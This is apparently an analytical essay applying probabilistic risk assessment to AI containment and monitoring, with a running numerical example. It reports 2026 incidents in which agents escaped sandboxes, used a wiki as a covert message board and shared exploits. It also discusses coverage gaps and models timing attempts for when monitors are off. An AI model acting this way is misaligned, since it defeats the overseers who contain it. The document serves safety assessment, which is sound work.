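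Anthropic had a similar problem. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that both Anthropic and Meta admitted after the Hugging Face attack that their own systems had, in ITPro's words, "gone rogue".

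That description doesn't fit the Irregular case well. The model was hacking as instructed, but the testers were wrong about where it was doing so. A company that counted only misbehaviour as dangerous attempts would leave this case out of its count of 20 a year, and a monitor looking for deception or disobedience might not flag it.

Misconfiguration can also make containment fail more often than tests suggest. In the running example, the 1 in 100 failure rate comes from attacks on a correctly configured sandbox. Suppose that one environment in 50 is misconfigured and fails to contain any attempt, and that attempts are spread evenly across environments. The overall failure rate is then 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 = 2.98%, which raises the estimated risk to about 0.03 incidents a year, 50% above the limit. More attacks on the correctly configured sandbox would not reveal this. The company would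 have to check whether each environment it uses matches the one it tested.

Containment can also be partial by design. OpenAI gave some agents an environment where they could read the internet but, it assumed, not write to it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that from May the agents used a German programming wiki as a message board, and kept posting after its administrator began deleting their pages. He restored the front page nine times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*. The activity stopped on 22 June, a day after addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in the site's logs. The administrator then spent five more weeks cleaning up. No automated system caught the activity, and four outside researchers later found it by working out what kind of website a restricted agent would look for.

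### What incomplete coverage does to the estimate

Before July, OpenAI's monitors covered many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of its coding agents. When OpenAI later tested these monitors on the July activity, it found them very effective at flagging it. A safety case that quoted only this detection rate would have badly overstated the reliability of monitoring in the evaluations, because the monitors did not cover them.

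Overall detection is coverage times the monitor's detection rate, so if the monitor in the running example runs on only 80% of activity, the company detects 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of all dangerous actions. It misses the other 24%, and the risk becomes:

20 attempts × 0.01 × 0.24 = 0.048 serious incidents a year

That is almost five times the original estimate and more than twice the limit, although the monitor itself is exactly as good as before.

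| Coverage | Dangerous actions missed | Serious incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.010 |
| 94% | 10.7% | 0.021 |
| 80% | 24% | 0.048 |
| 75% | 28.8% | 0.058 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.200 |

With this monitor, the company stays within the limit only if coverage is at least 94.7%. At 80% coverage, even a perfect monitor would miss a fifth of the dangerous actions, for a risk of 0.04, so building a better monitor wouldn't bring the company within the limit.

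Real monitoring coverage can fall well short of complete. In October, METR and Redwood published a review that found several gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the reviewers had not verified OpenAI's fixes. The reviewers estimated that 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from GPT-5.5 and stronger models qualified for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The estimate describes the system up to 21 July, and OpenAI has expanded it since. In the running example, any figure in that range would put the company over the limit.

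The formula assumes that dangerous attempts are spread evenly over covered and uncovered activity. In July they were concentrated in a few places. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each of them was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. The models' behavior also depended on the setting. In a later OpenAI experiment, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

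So hacking tests with impossible tasks and reduced safeguards were a particularly bad kind of work to leave unmonitored. Suppose monitoring covers 80% of activity, but half of the 20 attempts occur in the uncovered fifth. The company then detects only 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5% of them, and the risk is 0.105 a year, more than five times the limit. In a safety case, coverage should therefore mean the share of dangerous attempts that happen where the monitor is running. A company can't observe this share directly, but it can at least extend monitoring first to the work most likely to provoke such attempts. The count of 20 attempts also needs care, because a count measured with a product's usual instructions could be far too low for an evaluation without them.

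The same arithmetic applies to the response. If staff stop the model after only four alerts in five, as might happen when some alerts end like the one on 27 June, complete coverage with 95% detection again leaves 24% of the attempts unstopped. With 80% coverage as well, the company stops 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 60.8% of them, and the risk is about 0.078 a year. Each figure looks respectable on its own. (The calculation still treats containment and monitoring as independent, and a shared cause could make things worse.)

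### What a handful of incidents can establish

A single incident can be enough to reject a safety case. The company in the running example claims 0.01 serious incidents a year. If one happens in the first year, either the claim was wrong or an event with a 1% chance occurred. After one incident in one year, the standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is 0.025 to 5.6 a year. The whole interval is above the limit of 0.02, and any incidents the company missed would only raise the estimate.

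The case is weaker if someone picks out the company because it had an incident. Among ten companies that each really achieve 0.01 a year, the chance that at least one has an incident in a given year is almost 10%. After an incident, the company knows that its old figure was probably too low, but an interval whose top is more than 200 times its bottom is too wide to help it choose a new one.

The incidents of 2026 are even weaker evidence of how often containment fails per attempt, because nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts there were. Five escapes in 500 attempts would mean a failure rate of 1%, and five in 50,000 would mean 0.01%. Developers run models on a very large number of tasks (OpenAI's investigation covered millions of recorded runs), so a few escapes might be compatible with a low failure rate per attempt. But the known escapes might also be a small part of the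 total. Five known cases would suggest about ten escapes in all if people discover half of them, and about 50 if they discover one in ten.

The wiki case shows that a failure can go on for weeks without any automated system catching it. Hugging Face and the wiki's administrator noticed the failures because agents were interfering with their systems. An agent that escaped and only read a few web pages would probably have given nobody outside the company a reason to investigate. The known incidents are therefore likely to be more disruptive than the unknown ones, and a monitor that performs well on them may perform worse on the rest.

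Counting incidents over time has a similar problem. OpenAI now monitors far more of its training and evaluations than it did in July, so it should find escapes it would previously have missed. The number it reports could easily rise even in a year when actual escapes fall.

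## How does probabilistic risk assessment handle uncertainty about reliability?

The company in the running example estimates 0.01 serious incidents a year, half the acceptance limit, but its test results are also compatible with a risk well above the limit. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace have the same difficulty, because they see too few accidents to measure the risk directly and have to calculate it from uncertain failure rates. They use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they model the ways an accident can happen, estimate how likely each one is, and calculate how the uncertainty in the inputs affects the result.

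### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. In the running example, the initiating event is a dangerous attempt by the model, which happens 20 times a year. At the first branch, containment stops 19.8 of these attempts and lets 0.2 through. At the second, the monitor catches 0.19 of the 0.2 and misses 0.01. The path on which both safeguards fail ends in a serious incident, so the company's formula, 20 × 0.01 × 0.05, describes one path through a small tree. The tree for a nuclear plant has many paths, and the analyst adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in damage.

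A fault tree works in the opposite direction. It starts with a failure, such as an escaped model that nobody stops, and traces the possible causes. The analyst joins the causes with gates: an OR gate means that any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur together. Suppose the monitor is offline 2% of the time, misses 5% of dangerous actions when it is running, and raises alerts that staff handle too late 3% of the time. Any of the three lets the model continue, so they meet at an OR gate. If they are independent, the chance that the model continues is:

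1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97) = 9.7%

The risk is then 20 × 0.01 × 0.097 = 0.019 incidents a year, just under the limit. The miss rate accounts for only about half of that risk, and to draw the tree the company has to write down the two causes unrelated to detection. Analysts also use fault trees to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the accident, such as "containment fails and the monitor is offline".

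These trees describe chance. Even if the company knew all its rates exactly, it couldn't say in which year an incident would happen. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty. Testing can't reduce it, but can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), the current revision of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document NUREG-1855, divides epistemic uncertainty into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers, such as the 1% and the 5%. Model uncertainty concerns the structure of the calculation, such as the assumption that containment and monitoring fail independently. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the analysis leaves out. Methods for handling parameter uncertainty are fairly mature, but analysts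 usually treat the other two kinds much less formally.

### Replacing each rate with a distribution

To handle parameter uncertainty, an analyst replaces each single figure with a probability distribution, which shows how much weight each possible value deserves. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior (the distribution that represents belief before the tests) and updates it with the test results. For failure rates, a convenient family of priors works as if the analyst had already seen a few imaginary tests. If the prior is worth *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary successes, and *n* real tests produce *f* failures, the expected failure rate is:

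(f + a) / (n + a + b)

A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and is worth one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, is worth half of each and puts more weight on rates near 0% and near 100%. Applied to the company's tests, they give:

| | Observed rate | Expected rate, uniform prior | Expected rate, Jeffreys prior |
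|---|---|---|---|
| Containment (1 failure in 100) | 1% | 2/102 = 1.96% | 1.5/101 = 1.49% |
| Monitor (10 misses in 200) | 5% | 11/202 = 5.45% | 10.5/201 = 5.22% |
| Serious incidents a year | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.016 |

With the same data and the same limit of 0.02, the company fails under one prior and passes under the other. Nearly all of the difference comes from containment, which has only one real failure, so its estimate depends heavily on whether the prior adds a whole imaginary failure or half of one. The monitor has ten real misses, so the choice of prior affects its estimate much less.

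Both priors are unrealistic because they give even odds that an untested sandbox fails more than half the time, and a company that expected this would not have built the sandbox. Nuclear analysts can often choose a more realistic prior because they have databases of how similar pumps and valves performed at other plants. Drouin and colleagues expect greater uncertainty for new reactor designs, which lack an operating history, and suggest that experts extrapolate from other equipment. AI developers seem to have no comparable shared record of sandbox and monitor failures. Until they do, a company should at least choose its prior before it sees the test results, since afterwards it could pick whichever prior lets its safety measures pass.

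The choice of prior matters less with more tests. If the company made 600 containment attempts and 6 succeeded, the expected risk would be 0.013 with uniform priors and 0.011 with Jeffreys priors, both well under the limit.

The number of attempts is also an uncertain parameter. If the company thought 20 and 40 attempts a year were equally likely, it would expect 30 on average, and the result with Jeffreys priors would rise from 0.016 to 0.023. A company that puts distributions on its two failure rates but fixes the number of attempts at 20 has probably left out one of its larger uncertainties.

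Multiplying the two expected rates is only correct because the company learned about containment and the monitor from separate tests. When two parts of a system share one set of data, an error in that data affects both. Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. Imagine that the company puts a model behind two sandboxes of the same design and estimates the failure rate of each from the same 100 tests. With a uniform prior the expected rate is 1.96%, and squaring it gives a 0.038% chance that both fail. But the expected value of a square is larger than the square of the expected value:

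E(X²) = E(X)² + variance of X

With the variance included, the chance that both sandboxes fail is 0.057%, about one and a half times the figure without it. This correction applies even if the sandboxes fail independently, because they share a design, and if that design is worse than the tests suggested, both sandboxes are worse. Similarly, if one red team had tested both containment and monitoring and turned out to be weak, both would be less reliable than the tests suggested. Common-cause failure, in which one event defeats both sandboxes, is a separate problem.

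### Deciding on a mean or on a high percentile

To get the full distribution of the risk, an analyst draws a containment rate and a miss rate at random from their distributions, multiplies them by the number of attempts, and repeats this thousands of times. In the running example, the risk distribution has a long upper tail because a failure rate can be several times higher than the estimate but can't fall below zero.

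| How the company summarises its risk | Serious incidents a year | Within the limit of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rates multiplied | 0.010 | Yes |
| Mean, Jeffreys priors | 0.016 | Yes |
| Mean, uniform priors | 0.021 | No |
| 95th percentile, Jeffreys priors | 0.043 | No |
| 95th percentile, uniform priors | 0.054 | No |
| Both 95% upper bounds multiplied | 0.078 | No |

The last figure is more conservative than the others because it multiplies two upper bounds. Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being too low. If the tests were independent, the chance that both are too low is at most 1 in 400. The product is therefore near the 99th percentile of the distribution with uniform priors, although each bound is only a 95% bound. Multiplying the bounds for ten safeguards in a row would be far more conservative, which is one reason analysts propagate whole distributions instead of multiplying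 worst cases.

Whether a system passes can depend on whether the limit applies to the mean risk or to a high percentile. The mean risk is the expected number of incidents after accounting for the company's uncertainty. For a regulator overseeing a hundred such companies, the sum of their means is the best forecast of total incidents. But a system can pass on its mean even when there is a substantial chance that its true risk is too high. In the example, that chance is about 27% with Jeffreys priors and about 42% with uniform priors, where the mean just fails. Using the 95th percentile limits that chance to 5%. It also gives companies a much stronger reason to test, because they can lower their 95th percentile by learning more about a safeguard without improving it. However, some systems that are safe enough will fail. Even the company that made 600 containment attempts would have a 95th percentile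 between 0.022 and 0.024, slightly over the limit.

The NRC bases its decisions on the mean. According to Drouin and colleagues, the mean in a typical nuclear PRA lies between the 70th and 80th percentiles, so using it is already somewhat cautious. In the running example, it lies nearer the 60th. If the mean is acceptable but the 95th percentile is close to the limit, NRC staff still classify the application by its mean.

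They do not treat the limit as a sharp line, though. An application gets a fairly light review if its mean risk is at most a tenth of the guideline. As the mean approaches the guideline, reviewers look harder at the assumptions. When it is just above or below the guideline, they expect extra protective measures and will probably audit the assessment. They would probably treat means of 0.016 and 0.021 the same way if the limit were 0.02. This seems better than arguing about which prior is right, since such a small difference is weak evidence about the safeguards.

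### What a confident claim guarantees

Either prior also describes the company's beliefs in far more detail than anyone at the company is likely to have considered. An engineer may be willing to defend the statement "I am 95% confident that containment fails at most 1 time in 100" but have no view on whether a failure rate of 0.3% is more likely than one of 0.6%. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines claims of this sort, on the grounds that we can rarely be certain that a system is reliable.

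*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) develops conservative Bayesian inference, a way to work with partial beliefs. The assessor states only the probabilities for which there is strong evidence, and the calculation gives the worst result from any prior consistent with them.

For the engineer's statement, the worst case is easy to find. The 95% covers rates anywhere from 0% to 1%, so the worst prior puts all of it at exactly 1%. The statement doesn't restrict the other 5% at all, so the worst prior puts it on a sandbox that always fails. The probability that containment fails on the next attempt is then:

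0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

An equivalent form is 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0005, the doubt plus the bound minus their product. So 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% guarantees only that the overall probability of failure is at most 5.95%. If the monitor still misses 1 in 20, the risk in the running example could be as high as 0.06 incidents a year, three times the limit. Most of the 5.95% comes from the doubt, so a tighter bound at the same confidence would barely help. To guarantee at most 1%, the engineer would need, for example, 99.5% confidence that the rate is at most 0.5%.

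It is implausible that a sandbox which passed a design review has a 5% chance of failing every time, and a few tests are enough to rule that out. If the engineer's 95% confidence came from the design review, and the sandbox then held in ten tests out of ten, the method would give a worst-case failure probability of about 1.2%. After 100 clean tests it would be 1.02%. A little testing therefore lowers the worst case a lot, but only if the engineer did not already use those tests to reach 95% confidence.

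A single failure, by contrast, leaves the method unable to guarantee anything. One prior that fits the engineer's statement puts the 95% on a sandbox that never fails. A failed test rules out that possibility and leaves only the other 5%, which the statement doesn't restrict. The company in the running example, with its 1 failure in 100, would have to state and defend more detailed beliefs before it could use the method.

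Salako and Muhammad warn that this kind of assessment is conservative only for a particular question and statistical model. Their calculation assumes that the outcomes of successive tests are independent, and they cite earlier work showing that small departures from independence can change the answer significantly. If copies of one AI model kept trying the same few escape routes, the outcomes of their attempts would be far from independent.

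### When the calculation itself may be wrong

All of these figures assume that the company has the right formula. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. The argument might rest on a false theory, a poor model of the problem or a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

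P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The same formula works for an expected number of incidents. Suppose that the company trusts its safety case with 90% probability, and would expect 0.5 serious incidents a year if the safety case is wrong:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059 serious incidents a year

This is almost six times the original estimate and three times the limit. About 85% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so even a perfect monitor, which would reduce the 0.01 to zero, would leave a risk of 0.05. To get below the limit, the company would need to trust its argument with about 98% probability. (The engineer's 5.95% is a special case of the formula, in which being wrong means certain failure.)

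The weak point is the 0.5, which can't come from the company's tests because it describes a world in which those tests were misleading. If the company had assumed 0.1 instead, the total would be 0.019 and the safety case would pass. Values of this size are at least easy to imagine. If monitoring failed completely and containment worked as estimated, the company would have 0.2 incidents a year, and if containment failed completely while the monitor worked, it would have 1. But a formula can't be used to certify that a system is safe when its result depends so heavily on two guesses. It is more useful as a check on very low estimates. A company that claims one incident in 10 million years is also implicitly claiming that the chance of a serious mistake in its reasoning is tiny.

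Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. Running the collider was a one-off decision about a potential catastrophe, with no chance to learn from smaller failures. An AI company has more chances to discover that its safety argument is wrong before a catastrophe, if it investigates blocked and abandoned attempts.

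Nuclear analysts can put a probability on a model being right, but Drouin and colleagues describe this as unusual. Analysts more often choose one model and test how much the result depends on it. They list the assumptions, replace each one with a credible alternative, and recalculate. An assumption is "key" if an alternative could push the result up to or over the guideline. If the result is already at or over the guideline, every relevant assumption is key.

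Several of the earlier calculations for the running example were sensitivity tests of this sort. One misconfigured environment in 50 raised the risk to 0.03, and 80% coverage raised it to 0.048, so both assumptions are key and the company would have to justify them separately. Sensitivity tests don't require anyone to invent a probability that the argument is sound, but they cover only the alternatives that someone has thought of, usually one at a time.

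Analysts can also avoid the question by adopting a consensus model, one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used. The nuclear industry has such models for failures of standby equipment. It is hard to think of one for the rate at which an AI agent attempts to escape.

### How confidence falls in a long argument

The 90% in the example was a guess. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate such a figure from the parts of an argument. They used a fragment of a published safety case template, which argues that a model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The fragment claims that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises the safety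 case within five days, and the model goes offline within one more. Each of the three needs a side-claim that the evidence supports it, and a further side-claim says that the three together are sufficient, which makes seven parts in total.

Barrett and colleagues combined the seven confidence levels in two ways. The product method multiplies them. The other method adds up the doubts (one minus each confidence level) and subtracts the total from one. When they filled in illustrative values, such as 60% for detection, the product gave 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the second method gave no confidence at all. Working backwards, they found that 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each part:

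0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

They considered this extremely difficult to achieve, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts. If confidence in each of the fragment's seven parts were 95% instead, the product method would give only 70% confidence in the whole fragment.

These results assume that the seven parts are independent and that the claim needs every one of them. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that detection, revision and shutdown may depend on the same team and budget, so the three are likely to be good or bad together. In that case the product method is too pessimistic. If one hidden fact determined whether all seven parts held, 95% confidence in each would give 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues also list independence as an assumption of the second method, but adding up doubts gives a valid lower limit even if the parts aren't independent. So the 99.3% is the confidence a company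 needs in each part if it can't show how its doubts are related.

The failure of one part of a safety case also doesn't necessarily make the system dangerous, because the claim that part supported may still be true. Both methods penalise thoroughness, since a company that divides a vague step into five explicit ones adds five sources of doubt. The percentages are therefore probably better for comparing the parts of one safety case than for deciding whether it passes. Barrett and colleagues found that estimating improved the safety case even where the final number was hard to defend.

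The direction of the result still matters for the running example, where the company needed 98% trust in its whole argument to stay within the limit. If the argument had only seven independent parts, it would need 99.7% trust in each.

### What the analysis leaves out

Completeness uncertainty is even harder to handle. Drouin and colleagues distinguish omissions the analyst knows about from those nobody has recognised. As an example of the first kind, nuclear PRAs typically leave out the effects of ageing and organisational factors because there is no agreed way to model them.

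When an analyst knows that a model omits something, they can do a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome and checks whether the effect is still negligible. Suppose the company in the running example switches its monitor off for one hour of maintenance a month and has left this out of its model. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, 0.14% of them fall in those hours, and the added risk is 20 × 0.0014 × 0.01 = 0.0003 incidents a year. The company might conclude that it can ignore maintenance.

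That conclusion would be reasonable for a pump, because the timing of a pump's failures doesn't depend on whether the monitor is on. But a model that could tell when the monitor was off might save its attempts for those hours. If it made all 20 of them then, the risk would be 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, ten times the limit. A true bounding analysis for an AI system has to allow for this, and many omissions that look negligible on average will then be too large to ignore.

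An unrecognised omission can't be bounded, because there is nothing to calculate. Drouin and colleagues leave these omissions to other methods, such as safety margins.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that PRAs systematically underestimate the probability of outcomes such as the loss of a spacecraft's crew. The calculation implicitly treats the known causes of an accident as the only ones, and for a new system they may be a small fraction of the total. If the causes in the company's model made up a third of the real risk, the true figure would be 0.03 incidents a year, and if they made up a tenth, it would be 0.1. For example, an event tree in which each agent works alone has no branch for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents passed exploits to one another.

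### How past assessments compared with experience

The best-known early PRA is the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, which the NRC published in 1975. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three years later, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The group still thought event trees and fault trees were sound methods that the NRC should use more.

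In March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had by then run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years in total, so at WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of any core melt in that time was below 5%. One accident is weak evidence against an estimate, but it supports the review group's complaint more than the study's confidence. The accident also exposed a weakness in the alternative method. Until then, designers had mainly shown that a plant could survive a fixed list of severe accidents. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) recounts how Three Mile Island showed that more complicated sequences could fall outside such a list, which pushed the industry towards estimating how often they occur, as WASH-1400 had done.

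After the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Over the whole programme, from 1981 to 2011, NASA flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two in 135 flights would be 39% at the engineers' estimate and about one in a million at the managers' estimate.

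The managers' figure shows how wrong a confident judgement can be when nobody has to set out the sequence of failures behind it. It is little evidence about PRA, because it did not come from one. A later NASA analysis used a PRA model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk on the earliest missions at roughly 1 in 10. NASA could calculate this only after the two accidents had revealed the main dangers. So even a careful PRA before the first flight would probably have given far too low a figure, for the reason that Everett and Dezfuli give.

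In both programmes the stated uncertainty was too narrow, and the errors came largely from sources that the analysts' parameter distributions didn't cover. An AI company whose 95th percentile for the risk is 0.054 should therefore expect the true risk to exceed that figure more than 5% of the time. Two programmes are too few to show how far off a typical estimate is, and people remember the failures better than the assessments that held up.

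### Adapting the method to AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why the nuclear version of the method does not transfer directly. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, measure how often each one fails, and combine the rates. A neural network doesn't divide into parts like these, changes with each round of training, and can fail in ways its designers did not foresee. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling such a system to modelling a controller whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

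This objection is weaker for the safeguards than for the model. A sandbox, an alert system and an on-call rota are conventional enough to analyse with a fault tree. Two of the failures of 2026, a network misconfiguration and a run that staff let continue after an alert, fit easily on one. The number of attempts and the choice of where and when to make them are harder to estimate, because they depend on the model.

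In Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, assessors start from the model's capabilities, knowledge and access, and work systematically through the hazards each could create. They then trace the paths from those hazards to harm in society, including steps well beyond the developer's systems. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. The systematic search should help with known gaps, since assessors have to look beyond the risks people usually discuss. For risks that nobody can foresee, the framework calls for an "ample buffer" in the assessed risk.

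Where data are scarce, assessors using the framework also place likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example one order of magnitude wide, instead of estimating precise probabilities. The width reflects how little anyone knows about rare AI accidents. Such bands are enough to rank risks or to spot one that is a thousand times too high, but not to support a margin as small as a factor of two. In the running example, a band from 0.01 to 0.1 incidents a year contains the company's original estimate, its mean under either prior, both 95th percentiles and the acceptance limit.

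## How much do several safeguards help if they can fail together?

The company in the running example gets a low risk by combining two fairly ordinary safeguards. Containment alone would leave 0.2 serious incidents a year, and a monitor that catches 19 out of 20 escapes reduces this to 0.01. Engineers call this approach defence in depth. A system has several layers of protection, and each can prevent or limit harm when another fails. The risk falls this much only if whatever defeats one layer leaves the other working.

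### OpenAI's four layers

In November 2026 OpenAI described the defence in depth it uses from training to release. Its four layers are alignment, containment, monitoring and blocking safeguards. The blocking safeguards assess users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones.

The company relies on different layers at different stages, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises:

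| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Products for the public | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Containment is a main protection only at the first stage. In internal deployment, the models can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The three main protections at that stage all depend largely on neural networks behaving well or making good judgments. A safety case that lists four layers therefore has to show which of them substantially reduce risk at the stage it covers.

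The monitoring system that OpenAI describes has several levels. If each level passes on only what it finds suspicious, every level has to notice a dangerous action before a person hears about it, so the extra levels don't add protection. With three levels that each notice 95% of the dangerous actions they see, 0.95³ ≈ 86% of dangerous actions reach a person. Levels arranged this way save money and reduce false alarms, but they miss more dangerous actions.

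### What the multiplication assumes

The exact formula for two safeguards is:

P(both fail) = P(containment fails) × P(monitor misses, given that containment has failed)

The company used 5% for the second term, which it had measured by testing the monitor on 200 dangerous actions while everything else was working. That figure is correct only if the monitor performs equally well after an escape.

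Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider two systems that each fail at most once in 10,000 demands. They call it simplistic to multiply these rates and conclude that both systems will fail together at most once in 100 million demands. They see no feasible way to validate independence to that standard, and no strong reason to believe in it, because some situations are hard enough to make every component fail at once.

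Assuming that safeguards fail independently is tempting because it reduces the testing needed. A claim of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If a company divides the claim between two safeguards that each fail at most once in 100, it needs only 299 such tests of each, or about 600 in total, but it relies on the independence assumption in place of the other 29,400.

### The beta-factor model

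Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that redundancy can lose its effect when one event defeats several safeguards. They trace the first guidance on modelling these common-cause failures to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

The beta-factor model is the simplest method. It divides a component's failures into independent ones and ones with a shared cause, and β (beta) is the fraction with a shared cause. In this model, when the shared cause occurs, every component in the group fails, as the software company PTC explains in *Beta Factor Model*.

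Suppose a company puts a model behind two identical sandboxes. Each fails 1 time in 100, and β is 10%. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and each sandbox has a 0.009 chance of failing by itself:

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

This is almost 11 times the 0.0001 expected if the sandboxes failed independently. A third identical sandbox would reduce the total only to about 0.001, because the shared cause would defeat it too.

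Containment and monitoring are different kinds of safeguard, so for the running example β can mean the share of containment failures that also blind the monitor. If it is 10%, the monitor misses all of that tenth and its usual 5% of the rest:

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.00145

With 20 attempts a year, the risk is 0.029 serious incidents, nearly three times the original estimate and well above the limit of 0.02. Even if the company buys a monitor that fails only when the shared cause disables it, the risk is still 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.02, exactly the limit.

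| Containment failures that also blind the monitor | Incidents a year, monitor missing 5% of the rest | Incidents a year, monitor missing none of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.0195 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0290 | 0.0200 |
| 20% | 0.0480 | 0.0400 |
| 50% | 0.1050 | 0.1000 |

A better monitor can't buy back a shared weakness. With the existing monitor, the whole margin is gone once β reaches 5.3%.

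Better containment reduces the risk less if it leaves the shared causes of failure in place. Suppose the company halves the containment failures that leave the monitor working, from 0.9% to 0.45% of attempts, but doesn't reduce the 0.1% in which the monitor fails too. The risk falls to 0.0245, which is still above the limit. β rises from 10% to 18% because shared failures are now a larger fraction of all containment failures. A company that kept using 10% would calculate a risk of 0.016 and wrongly pass its own safety case.

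Testing the two safeguards separately would barely show that they tend to fail together. With a β of 10%, the monitor misses 14.5% of dangerous actions after an escape. But only 1 in 100 attempts leads to an escape, so the monitor's miss rate over all attempts rises from 5% to just 5.1%.

The beta-factor model loses little detail when there are only two safeguards, but it is crude for larger groups. It assumes that a shared cause disables every layer, when a cause that disables two of four layers may leave the other two working. Nuclear analysts therefore mostly use more detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, which gives separate probabilities for an event that disables two components, three components and so on.

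### What could defeat containment and monitoring together

The NRC looks for possible common-cause failures by grouping components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A sandbox and a monitor may run on the same machines, and the same people may configure them, even though the two seem to have little in common.

Shared infrastructure is the most familiar risk. If the monitor reads logs that pass through a server the model can take over, the model may be able to break out and hide its actions from the monitor in a single step. After the Hugging Face attack, in which agents had used an internal service as a message board, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments and reduced standing privileges, according to Help Net Security. Both changes should lower β because they reduce the number of things that several safeguards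 depend on.

A single misconfiguration can have the same effect. Suppose the company launches its environments from a template that sets both the network rules and the connection to the monitor. If 1 environment in 1,000 starts from an outdated template that sets neither, and attempts are spread evenly across environments, those environments alone add 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 incidents a year. This is the 10% case in the table (a tenth of a 1% failure rate is 1 in 1,000), though it sounds much less alarming as 1 in 1,000.

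OpenAI uses AI models as monitors, so a monitor may also resemble the agent it watches. If both learned from similar data, a bad justification that convinces the agent may convince the monitor too. Alignment and monitoring would then fail on the same action.

A more capable model can weaken every safeguard at once. A model that is better at finding software flaws will break out more often, and OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor and better at recognising tests. If a new model doubles both failure rates in the running example, the risk is 20 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.04, four times the original figure. A β measured on the old model would not predict this increase, because each safeguard has become weaker without any single event disabling both. The company would have to estimate all its rates again.

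### Why separately built software fails on the same inputs

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, they would make different mistakes and their versions would fail independently. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, the teams work from one specification, and the system compares the programs' outputs and accepts the majority answer.

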